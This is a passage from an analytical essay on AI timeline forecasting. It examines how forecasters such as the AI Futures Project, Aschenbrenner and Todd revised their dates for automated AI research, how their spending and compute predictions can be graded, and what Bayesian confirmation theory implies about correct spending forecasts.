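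The two-year item came partly from correcting mistakes. The older model implicitly assumed that software doesn't get harder to improve, so AI that doubled the speed of research would double the rate of progress indefinitely. It also overestimated how much AI would speed up progress in the years before the milestone, and about half of that overestimate came from a bug. Errors like these could have put a forecast years off even if its spending estimates were perfect.

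The one-year figure for compute and staff depends on how much the projections changed, so it is not a general rule. It would have been smaller if the new model didn't also let a shortage of experiments slow research. A larger shock has a larger effect, as in the simulation where stopping compute growth in 2027 delayed the automated coder by nine years.

### Adjusting what a model produces

Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo adjusted the December results to make their own forecasts. Lifland moved his median for the automated coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data. He gave a 10 percent chance that it would arrive by mid-2027 and a 10 percent chance that it would take until after 2085. He had similarly moved the older model's median for the superhuman coder from December 2028 to 2030, and by December 2025 he thought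 the later date looked closer to the truth. Kokotajlo added one year to the model's date and gave a 6 percent chance that general AI would still not exist in 2050.

Such adjustments can matter as much as the parameters. In a reply on the AI Futures Project's blog, Lifland guessed that the biggest difference between his adjustments and Kokotajlo's came from pure intuition. Kokotajlo feels that recent progress in coding agents will lead to an automated coder in 2027 or 2028, while Lifland feels it will take longer.

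Their medians have moved a lot in less than three years. The table draws on the posts in which they announced each change, including AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | General AI | 2027 | Not listed |
| February 2025 | General AI | 2028 | Not listed |
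| August 2025 | General AI | End of 2029 | Not listed |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | 2030 | Mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The April change, announced in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), came from evidence about capability. METR had measured longer time horizons for new models, both forecasters had adopted faster doubling times, and Kokotajlo had lowered the horizon he required for an automated coder. Neither forecaster cited a new forecast of spending or chips.

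In August the AI Futures Project added two alternatives to time horizons for estimating when the automated coder will arrive. One uses the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which the forecasters trust most, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no speed-up, so a simple version of the method assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a constant rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 for the automated coder. The time remaining is then

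5 × log₂((20 − 1)/(2 − 1)) = 5 × 4.25 = 21 months

This puts the automated coder in May 2028. The date depends heavily on today's uplift, which nobody has measured well. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4, which would bring the date forward to September 2027. Kokotajlo's lower bound of 1.04, based on a METR study, would delay it until spring 2030. Compute doesn't appear in this calculation, though slower compute growth could lengthen the doubling time.

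All three methods gave similar dates in the full model, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident in them. The agreement is encouraging, but less so than if the methods were independent. The same people chose the parameters for each method, and they acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their views. The methods also share the rest of the model, including its projections of compute and staff.

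Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, noted in August that nobody had updated those projections since December, although he expected more capital expenditure than he had in December. The dates therefore moved by more than a year during 2026 while the compute forecast behind them stayed the same. Halstead also thought the model was overconfident, so he lowered the results it gave him, from 70 to 60 percent for an automated coder by January 2030 and from nearly 90 to 80 percent for one by January 2035.

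### The November revision

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Their main reason is METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. They calculate that AI alone has sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's simulations had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November.

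They tried several simple extrapolations and a filtered version of their model, which keeps only the simulations that match the new estimate:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Model, filtered for a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Recent trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in the share of Anthropic's research that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Trend in how much faster staff say AI makes them | Mid-2028 |

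The filtered model gives the earliest date but is also the most sensitive to error, because it relies on a small and unusual group of simulations and treats 1.7 as if METR had measured it precisely. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that METR's estimate of the total acceleration ranges from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4-fold when models from other laboratories are included. If the total is 1.4-fold and AI causes 80 percent of it, as METR tentatively estimates, the speed-up from AI is only about 1.3-fold. Far more of the original simulations would probably fit that figure, and most of them presumably reach the milestone later. A better method would keep all the simulations and weight each by how well it fits METR's whole range.

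Lifland and colleagues got later dates when they added the condition that AI had sped up progress 1.2-fold by May. They wrote the post quickly and warn that it may contain errors, though they doubt any would change their main conclusions. They don't yet know why the observations were so unlikely under their model. If the model underestimated how much AI helps with research, filtering its simulations can only partly correct this, because they all share the same structure.

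Other readers of the METR study have changed their views less. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50 percent, though not far below. Naam rejects forecasts of this kind because he finds a gap between AI performance on benchmarks and on real work.

The November forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. The project has stated since August that its dates are conditional on progress going as fast as is technically feasible. An estimate of what will actually happen therefore has to include the chance of a slowdown. For example, if the probability for 2027 is 60 percent without a slowdown, and there is a 25 percent chance of one long enough to rule out 2027, the overall probability is 45 percent, which changes the forecast from "likely" to "slightly unlikely."

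### Automated research by 2030, or slower progress

A different approach is to estimate when automation is most likely from limits on spending and chips. Benjamin Todd's *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, published by 80,000 Hours and updated in October 2026, argues that compute and research staff can't keep growing at current rates much beyond 2030, so either AI will become good enough by about then to sustain its own progress, or progress will slow considerably.

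AI chips already take up about half of TSMC's most advanced production, so after one more doubling their supply can grow only as fast as TSMC builds factories. Those factories need lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips and come from a single company, ASML. Todd thinks that from 2029 ASML might be able to support only 20 percent annual growth in chip production. If chips also improve by 30 percent a year, compute grows by about 56 percent a year instead of tripling.

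At that rate, growth that now takes two years would take about five. Todd's range is three to five years, and the lower figures make sense if algorithms can make up for some of the missing compute. If growth in the research workforce also slowed dramatically, he thinks two years of progress at the current pace could take five to seven years.

Suppose that nobody knows how much compute automated research needs, and that each tenfold increase over a wide range is equally likely to be the one that reaches the requirement. The chance of success in a given year is then roughly proportional to that year's growth in the logarithm of compute. If the chance is 10 percent a year while compute triples annually, it falls to about 4 percent once growth slows to 56 percent a year. This is the strongest argument for assigning a higher annual probability to the years before 2030.

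The conclusion holds only if compute and staff drive progress, their growth stays fast until near 2030, and that growth then slows sharply. The second condition is doubtful because longer lead times could slow compute growth gradually from now on. Over the ten years from the end of 2026, compute grows 1,024-fold if it doubles every year, and about 1,170-fold if it triples every year for four years and then grows by 56 percent a year for six. The totals are similar, but steady doubling produces only 40 percent of the growth (on a logarithmic scale) by the end of 2030, compared with 62 percent in the other case. Slower, steadier growth makes automation less likely by 2030 and more likely afterwards, so 2030 is no longer much of a turning point.

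Faster research could also undermine the argument. Todd allows for this, since one of his two outcomes is AI that overcomes the limits. But AI could weaken the slowdown without completely replacing researchers. If slower compute growth alone would cut progress to 40 percent of its normal pace, and AI still made research 1.7 times as fast, the pace would be about 70 percent of normal. That may be too optimistic, because AI would probably help less if researchers were waiting for chips. Still, progress in the early 2030s could be slower than today's but fast enough to automate research a few years later.

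AI revenue might also ease the limits on compute by paying for more chip factories. Todd notes that revenue from frontier AI has grown more than threefold a year and could reach trillions of dollars, while TSMC has invested only about $150 billion over the last five years. New factories could keep compute growing well into the 2030s, but they probably wouldn't be ready in time to sustain growth through 2030, because each takes four to five years to build.

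Todd very roughly gives a 40 percent chance to transformative AI in the next few years, 30 percent to a slower path that gets there before 2036, and 30 percent to everything else. He adds that these numbers can easily move by 25 points from day to day. The argument supports putting more probability early than late better than it supports the 40 percent figure. It can't show that the requirement can be met by 2030. If AI continues to struggle with long, poorly defined projects, which Todd considers the best argument against his view, people could still be in charge of the research even if a great deal of compute arrives on time.

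### How expert panels compare

Panels of experts give much later dates. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (FRI, 2026) reports survey forecasts from April and May 2026 for when AI will outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

These medians assume that such AI will arrive before 2100. The experts' median probability that most of the panel will agree by 2100 that it exists was 80 percent. Multiplying that by one half, the conditional chance of arrival by 2050, gives roughly 40 percent, so the experts' unconditional median is later than 2050. Comparing the headline date with an unconditional forecast makes the experts seem to expect such AI sooner than they do.

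The difference in milestones explains some of the gap with the AI Futures dates, since AI could take over AI research well before it could do every office job. But Lifland and colleagues also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028, which is about as demanding as FRI's definition, so the rest of the gap must have other causes. FRI's panel answered months before METR published its study of Anthropic, and the panel's date depends on when most panellists agree that the AI exists, which might be some time after it does. FRI's question also allows for deliberate slowdowns. These differences seem unlikely to add up to twenty years, so the two groups probably disagree about AI itself.

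Survey answers also depend on the wording of the question. In the 2023 survey of AI academics, answers differed greatly depending on whether respondents had to give the probability of a milestone by a given year or the year in which it would reach a given probability, even though both wordings should elicit the same belief. A panel's median is a useful check on a model built by a few people who talk to each other every day, but a forecaster can learn little from it about how the experts think spending leads to automated research. To learn that, surveys would need conditional questions, such as the chance of an automated coder by 2030 if the leading developer's compute triples each year and the chance if it only doubles.

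## Grading past forecasts link by link

Nobody can fully grade a forecast of automated AI research until AI has automated the research or the forecast date has passed. But most linked forecasts also include earlier predictions about spending, chips, revenue or benchmark scores, and the dates for many of those have passed. Two forecasts with enough of these predictions to grade are *Situational Awareness*, which the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024, and AI 2027, which appeared in April 2025.

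### How to grade a forecast

1. Split the forecast into claims that each give a quantity, a value and a date. Nobody can grade "AI investment will soar", but "about $500 billion in 2026" can be right or wrong.
2. Assign each claim to a link in the chain, such as money, power, compute, algorithms, capability or research automation. Leave out claims that belong to no link, such as whether open-source models will keep up with the best ones.
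3. Choose the data source and the tolerance before looking at the result.
4. Grade inputs, such as spending and chips, separately from outcomes, such as what AI systems can do.
5. Mark a claim as open if it isn't due yet, and as unclear if nobody can measure it well enough.

The data used to grade a forecast must measure the quantity it predicted. Aschenbrenner expected AI's electricity use to roughly double each year. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, cites an S&P Global figure that data centres' grid power grew by 22 percent in 2025. That is far below doubling, but the figure includes power that many data centres use for work other than AI. If AI used a fifth of their power and then doubled its use while everything else stayed the same, the total would grow by only 20 percent.

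When a quantity grows exponentially, a grader can convert an error into a delay, as with an error in a compute requirement. For example, if training clusters grow 3.2-fold a year, a cluster half the forecast size is about seven months late. A tolerance of a factor of two seems reasonable for compute and power, because estimates of both are often uncertain by about that much. The tolerance for reported revenue should be tighter.

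Each link should be graded separately because an average across all claims mostly reflects whichever link has the most claims. A forecaster who makes nine correct predictions about chips and one wrong prediction about capability scores 90 percent, but their date for automated AI research could still be a decade off.

### Aschenbrenner's argument

In *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first part of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner measures progress in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. He estimates that training compute and the efficiency of algorithms each grow by about half an order of magnitude (3.2-fold) a year. Together they multiply effective compute by about ten each year. He adds the gains from "unhobbling", or getting more out of a model through changes such as giving it tools or letting it reason step by step. He finds these gains hard to put on the same scale, but thinks they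 are roughly as large as the other two.

Aschenbrenner then compares GPT-2, from 2019, to a preschooler and GPT-4, from 2023, to a smart high-school student. Between the two, effective compute grew by 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude. He expects it to grow by another 3 to 6 by the end of 2027, with a best guess of 5, and therefore expects another jump in ability of the same size. He concludes that it is "strikingly plausible" that models will be able to do the work of an AI researcher or engineer by 2027.

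The last step in Aschenbrenner's forecast, from effective compute to an automated researcher, is the weakest. Effective compute could grow exactly as he expects without producing one, because the compute trend doesn't show how far beyond a high-school student's abilities the next jump would take AI. He acknowledges large error bars and warns that progress could stall if developers run out of training data.

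*IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a later part, turns the compute trend into hardware:

| Year | Largest cluster (H100-equivalents) | Cost | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 100,000 | Billions of dollars | 0.1 GW |
| 2026 | 1 million | Tens of billions | 1 GW |
| 2028 | 10 million | Hundreds of billions | 10 GW |
| 2030 | 100 million | Over $1 trillion | 100 GW |

He expects total investment in AI to grow more slowly, roughly doubling each year from about $150 billion in 2024 to $500 billion in 2026 and $8 trillion in 2030. His 2027 claim doesn't depend on the trillion-dollar cluster, because he thinks a cluster costing about $100 billion or less will probably be enough for general AI. If construction slows after 2028, his 2030 figures could be badly wrong, but that wouldn't affect his most important prediction.

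### Three audits

Nathan Delisle checked the forecast after one year, in June 2025, by working out where each trend should have been. He found investment, chip production and total power close to forecast. Growth in effective compute also roughly matched it, though with more uncertainty. The largest known clusters were 7 to 11 months behind, with 100,000 to 150,000 chips when the trend implied about 300,000. Revenue was also several months behind.

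Some of Delisle's grades look generous. He compared a forecast of $300 billion of AI investment with about $320 billion of total capital spending at four companies, which includes spending unrelated to AI. His grade for that forecast still holds when only AI spending is counted. Dean projected that the same companies would spend about $183 billion on AI servers in 2025. Adding buildings and power equipment in Epoch AI's proportions brings the total to about $270 billion, not counting other companies.

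The grade for power is harder to defend. Aschenbrenner's trend implied that AI would use about 3 percent of American electricity in 2025. Delisle's figure of 2.3 to 2.9 percent includes capacity that companies had contracted or were still building, as well as capacity already in use. He also marked every chip target as met, although the target for AI chips' share of TSMC's advanced production was in the mid-teens and his own figures put it at only 6 to 7 percent.

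*How did Leopold do* (2026), by Jamie Harris, is a second audit. Anthropic's Claude checked Aschenbrenner's main claims in March 2026, and Google's Gemini criticised the results in two rounds. Harris supplied the prompts and the framing. The audit rated investment and algorithmic efficiency as ahead of forecast, and revenue as behind. Aschenbrenner had suggested that a large technology company could reach $100 billion of annualised AI revenue by mid-2026, and the audit gave $60 billion as the best figure so far.

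A commenter replied that Anthropic's revenue was actually about $20 billion. A third audit, published in June 2026 and also called *Situational Awareness* (2026), cites reports of revenue of more than $25 billion for OpenAI and $19 to 20 billion for Anthropic that spring. Revenue is among the easiest quantities to look up, so a gap this large is a good reason to check an AI grader's figures against the original reports. The gap may come from counting different products or companies, which is another reason to choose the data source in advance.

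The June scorecard rates compute and investment as on track and leaves the 2027 claim open. It takes its grade for effective compute from Delisle, so the three audits are not three independent checks. Most usefully, it states in advance what would change each grade. For example, it will mark the scaling claim as wrong if the next generation of models falls more than one order of magnitude below the trend. That tolerance is very loose, since it equals a year of growth in effective compute or two years of growth in training compute.

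### The forecast in late 2026

The table uses figures from earlier sections, except for revenue. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July.

| Aschenbrenner's claim | Evidence in late 2026 | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Largest cluster has about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 | Colossus 2 has about 1.5 million | Met |
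| Largest cluster needs about 1 GW in 2026 | Colossus 2 has about 1.2 GW of IT power | Met |
| World AI investment reaches about $500 billion in 2026 | Probably over $530 billion at four companies | Met or exceeded |
| Chip makers ship tens of millions of H100-equivalents in 2026 | About 30 million | Met |
| AI chips take about 25% of TSMC's advanced production in 2026 | About half | Exceeded |
| AI uses 5% of American electricity in 2026 | Estimates differ too much | Unclear |
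| Algorithms become about 3.2 times as efficient each year | Estimates from under 1.5 to 3.5 times | Unclear |
| A large technology company has $100 billion of annualised AI revenue by mid-2026 | Anthropic had about $65 billion | Behind |
| AI can do an AI researcher's work by 2027 | Not yet due | Open |
| A 100 GW, trillion-dollar cluster exists around 2030 | Not yet due | Open |

The investment figure is half of the four largest cloud companies' capital spending, the share assumed to go to AI servers, plus spending on buildings and power equipment. The chip figure applies the past year's 2.6-fold growth in world compute to the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025.

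The largest cluster was well behind forecast in mid-2025 and ahead of it about 18 months later. Big sites add capacity in large steps, so a grade at a single date can mislead in either direction. Several companies share Colossus 2, so a claim about the largest training run, rather than the largest site, should be graded "unclear".

Five percent of American electricity is an average of about 24 GW. EPRI's forecast implies that AI data centres worldwide need only about 16 GW in 2026. A chip count gives 34 to 45 GW, if 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025, the number grew 2.6-fold, and each can draw about 1.1 kW of site power. The claim could therefore be clearly wrong or roughly right, depending on which estimate is used.

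Anthropic's revenue of about $65 billion was roughly four months behind the $100 billion forecast, if revenue doubles every six months as Aschenbrenner assumed. However, he was thinking of companies such as Google and Microsoft, for which $100 billion would be only part of their business, so a strict grader would ignore Anthropic.

The good grades for 2026 are weaker evidence about 2030 than they may seem. Aschenbrenner assumes that each H100-equivalent will keep needing about 1 kW, so his forecasts of compute and power grow at the same rate. According to Epoch AI's trends, compute at the largest site doubles every seven months but power only every ten. If both trends continued from Colossus 2, the largest site at the end of 2030 would have about 190 million H100-equivalents, nearly twice his forecast, but would need only about 38 GW. EPRI expects even less, 4 to 16 GW for the largest training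 run. His compute forecast could therefore be right even if his power forecast is wrong.

### How the authors of AI 2027 graded themselves

AI 2027 is a detailed story in which AI automates coding and becomes superintelligent during 2027. In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo compared the pace of real AI progress with the story's. If an event that the story places six months after its publication takes twelve months to happen, the pace is 50 percent. They estimated that overall progress in 2025 was about 65 percent of the forecast pace, and the project later raised its estimate to about 75 percent.

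The first two rows below compare Dean's forecasts for AI 2027 with Epoch AI's later estimates. The others come from the project's own grading.

| Quantity | AI 2027 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| World AI compute, end of 2025 | 18 million H100-equivalents | About 20 million sold, 12 to 16 million running |
| Leading company's compute, end of 2025 | About 1.6 million H100-equivalents | About 1.7 million (OpenAI) |
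| Leading company's annualised revenue, 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Central forecast | 1.04 times the forecast pace |
| How much AI speeds up AI research | Rising through 2025 | Behind |

The compute and revenue forecasts were close. The 1.6 million figure is Dean's estimate of 460,000 H100-equivalents for OpenAI at the end of 2024, multiplied by the 3.4-fold annual growth he projected for the leading company. The project also rated compute growth as mostly on pace, except possibly for the largest training run.

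The clearest miss was on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI fixes real software problems. The best score was 72 percent when the forecast appeared. The forecast predicted a gain of 13 points within a few months, but the actual gain was 2.5 points. Respondents to a separate survey were also too optimistic, predicting a score of 88 percent by the end of 2025, when the result was 81 percent. But they underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half.

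The grade for time horizons depends on which version of the forecast is used. Progress was only 66 percent as fast as the project's published graph predicted, but that graph contained an error. Progress was 4 percent faster than in a typical run of the model behind the forecast. A grader should use the model run to judge whether the method worked, and the graph to judge whether readers got good information.

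The forecast for the speed-up from AI got a poor grade partly because its starting estimate was too high. AI Futures Project published AI 2027 before METR released its trial in which AI tools made experienced programmers slower. The project now believes that the speed-up in late 2025 was about what it had originally assumed for early 2025. One of the graders explains in a comment at Second Thoughts that the low score mostly reflects this revised estimate of the starting level, not slow growth.

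The overall grade also depends on the averaging method. Weighting each category equally gives 58 to 66 percent, while weighting each prediction equally gives a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent. The second method gives higher results largely because 7 of the 15 predictions concern compute. If those seven averaged 100 percent, meaning exactly on pace, the other eight would have averaged about 53 percent. The authors prefer the first method because most of their uncertainty is about what a given amount of compute can do, not how much compute there will be.

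At 65 percent of the forecast pace, the story's 2027 events would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75 percent, they would run from about August 2027 to the end of 2028. Adjusting for an expected slowdown in the growth of compute and staff moved the dates at 65 percent to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

AI 2027 was not a median forecast when it appeared, so a pace below 100 percent is less of a failure than it seems. Lifland explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that its timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when writing began. By February 2025, Kokotajlo's median for general AI had moved from 2027 to 2028. The time from April 2025 to mid-2027 is about 68 percent of the time from April 2025 to mid-2028, so the measured pace is close to what Kokotajlo expected at publication.

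Several of these grades have probably changed since. AI 2027 forecast that its leading company would have $55 billion in annualised revenue in 2026, and Anthropic passed that by July. AI 2027 also forecast that AI would make research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. In November, Lifland and colleagues estimated a 1.7-fold speed-up at Anthropic, which would be close to the forecast, but other readings of the same data give about 1.3.

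Time horizons now look to be growing more slowly than forecast. The central forecast was an 80% horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. GPT-6 Astra had a 50% horizon of about 40 hours in September. If that kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would reach about 85 hours by the end of December, and the 80% horizon would be shorter. But METR changed its test suite during the year, which may explain part of the gap.

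### Why grades are unreliable

Companies rarely disclose how much compute they use to train their best models. The AI Futures Project's best guess was that by early 2026 nobody had completed a training run substantially larger than GPT-4.5's, but it could not rule one out. Delisle had no usable estimates for OpenAI's reasoning models or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most capable models of the time, so he had to leave them out. His grade for training compute therefore relies on models whose developers disclosed more or whose compute was easier to guess.

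Even with a compute estimate, a grader can easily change the result by choosing whether to count overheads. By the standard formula, Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used about 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just over a sixth of the amount on Aschenbrenner's trend. Delisle suggests that adding overheads could bring it close to the trend. But the trend starts from a GPT-4 estimate that leaves out the same overheads, so a fair comparison would add them to both models or to neither.

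A grade is circular if it uses the evidence behind the original forecast. Aschenbrenner took his rate of algorithmic progress partly from Epoch AI's study of language models from 2012 to 2023. Rechecking that study can show that he reported it correctly, but not that algorithms improved after 2024 as he predicted. The gains from unhobbling are even harder to check. Delisle graded them against a benchmark of half an order of magnitude a year by converting results from many separate techniques into equivalent compute. His range was 0.2 to 0.9 orders of magnitude a year, wide enough to include both slow and very fast progress.

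Benchmarks often stop being informative before a forecast comes due. Sarma and colleagues cite MMLU, a knowledge test covering 57 subjects. GPT-3 scored about 43 percent in 2020, and GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent in 2023, close to human experts. Many leading models then clustered within a few points of each other, so MMLU was hardly usable for testing a forecast of further progress. Models can also score high because the test questions were in their training data. In one study, GPT-4 correctly guessed missing answer options in MMLU 57 percent of the time.

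A correct benchmark forecast may also reveal little about a forecaster's dates. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher scores on tests such as FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. But someone who thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to progress towards human-level AI can expect the same scores and a much later date.

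Forecasters who grade their own work choose the weights, corrections and comparison dates, and they know which choices would make them look better. Lifland and Kokotajlo published their calculations and chose the less flattering average, which is reassuring, but an outsider might have judged the error in the time-horizon graph more harshly. The June scorecard also discloses an interest, since its author runs the website that hosts a live version of it.

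Vague milestones cause the most trouble when grading the most important claims. Aschenbrenner called his 2027 claim "strikingly plausible", which could mean 30 percent or 70 percent. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. If the claim doesn't come true by the deadline, a 30 percent forecast scores 0.09 and a 70 percent forecast scores 0.49.

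The milestone is unclear too. Aschenbrenner means AI that could "fully automate" his own or his friends' jobs. The June scorecard will mark the claim wrong if no system has automated a "meaningful fraction" of AI research engineering by 1 January 2028. Its author is still asking for suggestions on how to define "meaningful". By Anthropic's own rating, Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research work in August 2026. That could pass the scorecard's test, but it falls far short of Aschenbrenner's.

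Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027* gives Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027 about a 6 percent chance of coming true, under a more precise definition that its author first had to write. He credits Anthropic for making a prediction at all, but wishes it had included intermediate predictions that people could check earlier.

### How much of a track record the field has

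Sarma and colleagues conclude that forecasters of general AI have no resolved forecasts that could be used to measure their calibration, which is whether events they call 70 percent likely happen about 70 percent of the time. General AI will arrive at most once, and it hasn't yet. Good calibration on short, precise questions may not carry over to long, vague ones. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 older predictions of AI timelines, which found experts' forecasts "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and past failed predictions." Many of those predictions were informal, so the result is more a reason to be wary of expert authority than a measure of how accurate today's forecasting models are.

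They also find that influential forecasting models usually come from one team or person, and that outsiders haven't systematically tried to reproduce the results, find coding errors or test other assumptions. They recommend that independent institutions do this work, as such institutions already do for climate and economic models.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors* describes how John Crox checked the inputs to Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model and Tom Davidson's later one against Epoch AI's data. Both models were close on spending and the price of compute. But Cotra had expected algorithms to become about 30 percent more efficient each year, and the data implied about 200 percent. She had based her estimate mainly on one study of image recognition and then lowered it. She had said that she spent less time on this estimate than on any other main part of the model.

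Cotra's inputs implied that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold. At her rate, each tenfold increase takes 1.8 years instead of slightly less than one. Correcting only the figure for algorithms reduces the 1.8 years to 1.1, so the algorithms link accounts for most of the error. Nobody can grade Crox's updated version of Davidson's model yet, because its forecast date for general AI, 2030, hasn't arrived.

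Another difficulty, according to Sarma and colleagues, is that forecasts can influence what they predict. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, became a target that chip makers planned around. Forecasts of rapid AI progress may similarly attract investment. If investors build larger data centres partly because they believe such a forecast, the forecast's spending predictions will tend to come true whether or not its date for automated research is right.

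## What a correct spending forecast says about the timeline

If a forecaster correctly predicts how much money and power AI will get, readers should usually believe the forecaster's date for automated research somewhat more. In the invented three-path example, learning that the leading developer's compute stays on trend raises the chance of an automated coder by the end of 2030 from 33 to 50 percent. That is a substantial increase, but the date is still as likely to be wrong as right.

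Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence, gives the size of the change. It multiplies the old probability of a claim by how likely the evidence is if the claim is true, then divides by how likely the evidence is overall. Compute stays on trend in 30 percent of all cases, but in 45 percent of the cases in which an automated coder arrives by 2030. Learning that compute stays on trend therefore raises the probability of an automated coder by 2030 from 33 percent to 33 × 45/30, or about 50 percent.

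Readers rarely learn for certain which path compute will take. More often they learn that a company has announced a large budget, which it might also do on a path where much of the money never turns into working chips. Suppose such an announcement is twice as likely on the trend path as on either of the others. To update, multiply each path's chance by the relative likelihood of the announcement, then rescale the results so that they add up to 100 percent:

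| Path | Chance before | Relative likelihood | Product | Chance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend | 30% | 2 | 60 | 46% |
| Slowdown | 50% | 1 | 50 | 38% |
| Stall | 20% | 1 | 20 | 15% |

With these new chances, the probability of an automated coder by 2030 is about 37 percent, only four points higher than before. An announcement ten times as likely on the trend path as off it would raise the probability to 45 percent. No announcement could raise it above 50 percent just by showing which path compute will take. News about power is usually even weaker evidence, because a developer can use the same gigawatts to serve customers instead of doing research.

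Time passing without an automated coder is also evidence. Suppose that at the end of 2028 compute is on trend and certain to stay there until 2030, but nobody has built an automated coder. The example gave the trend path a 25 percent chance of one by 2028 and a 50 percent chance by 2030. The chance that one arrives in the remaining two years is now 25/75, or 33 percent. This is the same as the original forecast, because the lack of an automated coder has lowered the probability as much as the compute trend raised it.

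### Evidence for half of a forecast

A linked forecast is a joint claim, such as "compute will stay on trend, and an automated coder will exist by 2030". In the example, the probability of this claim starts at 0.3 × 50 = 15 percent and rises to 50 percent once compute stays on trend. Readers can easily mistake this more than threefold increase for strong support for the date.

The table compares the example with two other possible links between compute and automation. All three start with a 33 percent chance of an automated coder by 2030.

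| Effect of compute growth on automation | Joint claim, before and after | Automated coder by 2030, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Helps (50% on trend, 26% otherwise) | 15% → 50% | 33% → 50% |
| Makes no difference (33% either way) | 10% → 33% | 33% → 33% |
| Hinders (20% on trend, 39% otherwise) | 6% → 20% | 33% → 20% |

The joint claim becomes 3.3 times as likely in every row, even those where the date becomes less likely. Compute growth could hinder automation if, for instance, developers who can always buy more chips put less effort into automating their research.

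Philosophers of science call this the problem of irrelevant conjunction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it first arose for the hypothetico-deductive account of confirmation, under which evidence confirms a hypothesis if the hypothesis logically implies it. If a hypothesis *H* implies some evidence, so does "*H* and *X*", for any *X*. On this account, a planet appearing where Newton's theory predicts would confirm "Newton's theory is true and it will rain in Paris on Friday".

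Bayesians, who define confirmation as a rise in probability, accept that the evidence confirms the joint claim but add that it does so less strongly. Fitelson (2002), in *Putting the Irrelevance Back Into the Problem of Irrelevant Conjunction*, argued that the existing versions of this reply were inadequate and proposed a better one. Hawthorne and Fitelson (2004), in *Re-solving Irrelevant Conjunction with Probabilistic Independence*, then simplified it. They count *X* as irrelevant if, once we assume *H*, adding *X* doesn't change how likely the evidence is. In that case

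rise in P(*H* and *X*) = P(*X* if *H*) × rise in P(*H*)

In the example, the probability that compute stays on trend rises by 70 points, from 30 to 100 percent. The probability of the joint claim, which adds *X*, rises by only 35 points, from 15 to 50 percent. But if we measure support by ratios, the two gain equally, since both probabilities become 3.3 times as high. A reader who looks only at the ratio will not notice that the evidence bore on just one part of the joint claim.

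*Irrelevant Conjunction* (Crupi and Tentori 2010) was the first paper to describe a similar puzzle about evidence against a hypothesis. If compute falls behind, the probability of the claim about compute drops by 30 points, from 30 percent to zero, while the probability of the joint claim drops by only 15. By this measure, a forecaster could make a failed prediction look less bad by attaching another claim to it.

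None of this establishes how much to believe *X* itself. Evidence that confirms a claim doesn't always confirm everything that follows from it. Philosophers call the assumption that it does the special consequence condition. An automated coder by 2030 follows from the joint claim, so under this condition any support for the compute forecast would also support the date. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample to the condition. Suppose we learn that a company's revenue rose last year, but we don't know its industry. This makes it more likely that revenue rose at every company in the industry. But it could make it less likely that revenue rose at one particular competitor, because the company may have taken that competitor's customers.

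### When success on spending supports the date

A correct compute forecast supports the predicted date for automated AI research if compute helps cause capability, as in the first row of the table. How much support it gives depends on how much more likely automation is with the extra compute than without it. People disagree about that difference in the debates over scaling and over whether labour can replace experiments, and a spending figure can't settle either debate.

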